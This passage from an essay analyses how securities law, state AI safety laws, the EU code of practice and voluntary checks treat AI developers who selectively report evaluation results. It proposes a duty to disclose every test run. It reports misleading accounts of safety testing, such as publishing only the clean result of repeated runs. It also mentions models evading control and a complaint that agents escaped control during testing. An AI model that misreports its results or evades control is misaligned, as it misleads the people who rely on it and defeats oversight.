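By this standard, the psychologist's heart-rate paper is a half-truth, and a study she never published is a pure omission. A developer that tells investors its model passed a safety test, without mentioning nine earlier failures, has also told a half-truth. If it never mentions the test, investors can't use this rule against it, however alarming the results were.

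Moab objected that companies would escape liability for hiding facts they were legally required to disclose. The Supreme Court answered that the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules. Congress also made companies liable for pure omissions in registration statements, which they file before selling shares to the public. Both remedies depend on another rule requiring disclosure of the fact, and no SEC rule specifically requires companies to disclose the results of AI evaluations.

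An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must also prove that the company intended to deceive or, in most courts, that it was reckless. The Court declined to say exactly when an omission turns a statement into a half-truth, and a developer would probably contest that point first.

Nobody seems to have brought a securities case over selectively reported AI evaluations. Authorities have so far mostly pursued cruder deceptions. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of a shopping app called nate of telling investors that AI was completing purchases when human workers were doing almost all of them. Prosecutors could also use the wire-fraud law, as they did against Scott Harkonen for his press release.

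### State laws on catastrophic risk

Three American states and the European Union have laws aimed directly at the developers of the most powerful models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
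| State of mind | Exempts statements that were reasonable and in good faith | Good-faith exemption | Exempts statements that were reasonable and in good faith | Intent or negligence |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Known penalties so far | None | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | None |

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers may not make any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps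 with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The New York State Senate's text uses the same definition.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers the most dangerous kind of selective reporting, but it doesn't cover a developer that exaggerates its model's mathematics score without mentioning catastrophic risk. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer that violates the ban breaks the law, but SB 53 provides no fine for it. The highest fine is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold and would have little effect on most of its larger rivals.

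SB 53's good-faith exemption covers a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. If a company's staff ran the same safety test ten times and published only the one clean result, sincerely believing this was allowed, they would meet the first condition but probably fail the second. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than American research misconduct rules, which require a committee to show at least recklessness.

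Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of the assessments they made under the framework, the results, and the role outsiders played, which they can include in a system card. This reporting duty covers only assessments made under the framework, so a developer could try to classify an unwelcome test as informal exploration, much as the psychologist might call a failed study a pilot.

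The law has clearer rules for information that developers remove from a published document. A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If it leaves a test out of the document, readers see no sign that anything is missing.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis for the California Legislature records that they added the good-faith exemption, cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made confidential any assessments of models that a company uses only internally. Those assessments go to a state agency instead of the public.

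A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban would discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all, since they can avoid misleading statements by saying nothing. This worry is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, but less so for the reports, because a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments and the ban covers that summary.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California, New York requires a report with each new or substantially modified model and prohibits misleading statements. These laws could still face a federal challenge. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted in July that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York law, but thought the Illinois law was more vulnerable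 to one because it requires audits.

### What the Illinois auditors will see

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. Wilson Sonsini describes the audit requirement as the first in any US state AI law.

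The auditor will check compliance with the section of the act that covers frameworks, reports and misleading statements. It will be entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. An auditor could therefore argue that it needs the records of every test, since it can't otherwise tell whether a summary is misleading. The developer could reply that the published results and their supporting data are enough. The act leaves this question open, and regulators could usefully settle it before the audits begin.

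Even a thorough auditor may not be able to tell the public much. The developer can require the auditor to work on the company's premises and can restrict its notes. The auditor has to describe material deviations from the rules, but the act doesn't require it to list the tests the developer left out. The developer publishes the report with redactions, and the state's copies of any unredacted version are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Readers would still benefit if the auditor only confirmed that it had compared the summary with a complete log of tests.

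### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them one way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model covered by the code's safety chapter, including their evaluation results. The public receives at most a summary. The Commission can request further documents, test the model itself, and fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incomplete or misleading information. A European official can therefore demand the results of an unreported test, while an American customer or investor would have to go to court to do so. But the official has to suspect that the test exists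 or ask for a list of all tests.

### Voluntary checks

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. A framework can state in advance which test results would lead the company to add safeguards or delay a release, but it usually doesn't give outsiders access to the tests. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. If such a company promised in its framework to report every run, reporting would become a legal duty, which gives the company a reason not to make the promise.

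The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The auditor could look for unreported tests if a company gave it the records, but nobody outside the company could compel it to hand them over, and the accord adds no penalty for refusing.

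Embedded evaluators might see more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can hear about a test that went badly and may be able to search the logs themselves, while an evaluator who tests only the finished model would learn nothing about the versions that failed. Evaluators also need the right to publish what they find without the company's approval, or the company can report their findings as selectively as its own.

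Employees are probably the most likely to know about an omitted test. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report the company to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe it has violated the law. Large developers must also let these staff report problems anonymously inside the company. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, although a contractor may run the test and know that the result was omitted.

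### Research that companies kept back

In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings in which American school districts accused Meta of suppressing research about Facebook's effects. In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts alleged that Meta then ended the research without publishing the results. A Meta spokesman said the company stopped the study because its methods were flawed.

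That may be true, since people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better. But a company can publish a flawed study and explain the flaw, as Schneider and colleagues did with the experiment they discarded. Readers who learn about Project Mercury from a lawsuit have to choose between accounts from two parties with a stake in the case.

A second allegation concerns OpenAI. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two economic researchers had left partly because of this. OpenAI said that its economic research was rigorous and that it had expanded the work. Wired relied largely on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't tell whether the company suppressed any particular finding or chose other projects.

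California's dispute with OpenAI is also partly about withheld records. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, which says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. Unlike an outside researcher, who could only ask for the records, a court can order OpenAI to produce them.

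None of these companies has been found to have committed research misconduct, and such a finding would be difficult under the codes. LOWI has held that a university scientist can also leave a study unpublished without violating the Dutch code. The complaint against a company is stronger if it publishes reassuring results while withholding others on the same subject, because it is then telling a half-truth.

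### Why research norms might apply

One argument for applying research norms to developers is that people rely on their results to make decisions. A hospital choosing a model, or an official deciding whether to restrict one, relies on the numbers in a system card much as a doctor relies on a drug trial. If the developer publishes only the best of ten runs, the reader's estimate is too high by the same amount whether the runs took place in a company or a university.

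Readers of a system card can seldom repeat a developer's safety evaluations. They don't have the unreleased versions of the model or the version without safeguards, and some tests are too expensive for most outsiders. They therefore depend on the developer's honesty more than the psychologist's readers depend on hers.

Developers also benefit from the reputation of science. They describe their evaluations in the language of research, with baselines and confidence intervals, and they employ scientists who publish at the same conferences as academics. If a company wants readers to trust a table as a scientific measurement, readers can reasonably expect it to mention the other measurements it took.

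### Where the comparison breaks down

One objection is that a system card is partly product information. That is a good reason not to demand a full report on every discarded model version, just as nobody expects a car maker to advertise every prototype that broke down. But it doesn't excuse a misleading score for the version on sale. Harkonen's press release was also partly product information, and the jury still found it fraudulent.

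The American rule requires a significant departure from accepted practice, but AI developers have hardly any settled practice to depart from. When California's lawmakers passed SB 53, they found that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient". A developer accused of hiding abandoned runs would have a good defence under the American rule if it could point to rivals that don't report theirs, even though readers would be just as misled.

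Evaluation methods also change within months, as ARC Prize's second harness showed, so a company that had to follow a plan from the spring might be running an obsolete test by autumn. But medicine's CONSORT guidelines already allow plans to change, as long as researchers declare the changes. A developer could replace its harness every week and still report how many runs it made with each one.

The lack of an independent body is harder to answer. Universities also investigate their own researchers, but Dutch researchers can ask LOWI for a second opinion, and the Office of Research Integrity oversees many American cases. If the psychologist's new company investigated the missing measures, the managers who wanted a reassuring system card might choose the investigators. They could clear her to protect the product. They could also blame her for an omission they had ordered, since integrity codes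 are mostly about individuals and a large organisation produces a system card.

### A duty to disclose without a misconduct trial

These objections mostly concern the misconduct procedure rather than the duty to disclose. A middle position would be that developers owe readers the same honest disclosure as researchers do but should not face research misconduct proceedings. With each important result, a developer would name the version it tested, state how many runs it made on that version, explain when and why it stopped, and mention any results it left out. It could withhold dangerous details as long as it said so.

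This position is easy to apply to the Llama 4 episode. Within a day of the first complaint, Meta could have added one sentence identifying the model that earned the score. No one needed to establish what the staff had intended or which code of conduct they worked under.

The developer that repeats a 100-trial safety test until it gets a clean result is a more serious case, and the middle position still applies. Publishing only the clean result breaches the duty. If the test concerned catastrophic risk, a large developer might also have violated SB 53, and the attorney general could seek a penalty without calling it "misconduct". Fewer rules cover selective reporting of an ordinary benchmark. Consumer law may apply if the score misled customers, but otherwise the only sanction is criticism.

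The position is weakest when an individual deceives the company. Suppose an evaluator invents a thousand clean trials because she is behind schedule. That is fabrication by any definition, but the company can dismiss her without telling anyone. A university would also have to consider whether journals should correct her earlier papers. The duty to disclose should therefore require the company to correct every system card that relied on her work, even though the company decides how to punish her.

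Another weakness is that a duty to describe tests honestly doesn't oblige anyone to publish. A developer could release a model with no system card. The state laws fill much of this gap for catastrophic risks by requiring a report. For other tests, companies would have the same freedom not to publish that LOWI allows researchers, and readers would have to treat the lack of evidence as a reason for caution.

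A duty that no tribunal enforces could fairly be called mere advice, but developers could give it more force by adding a signed statement to each system card, such as "We ran this test 14 times on the released version, and the table includes all 14." United States law punishes false statements much more readily than silence, as *Macquarie* demonstrates. If an executive signed that statement after seeing 15 runs, investors could point to a false statement rather than a pure omission, and so could California's attorney general if the test concerned catastrophic risk. Auditors and employees would also know what to check. If a company refused to sign, its customers could ask why.
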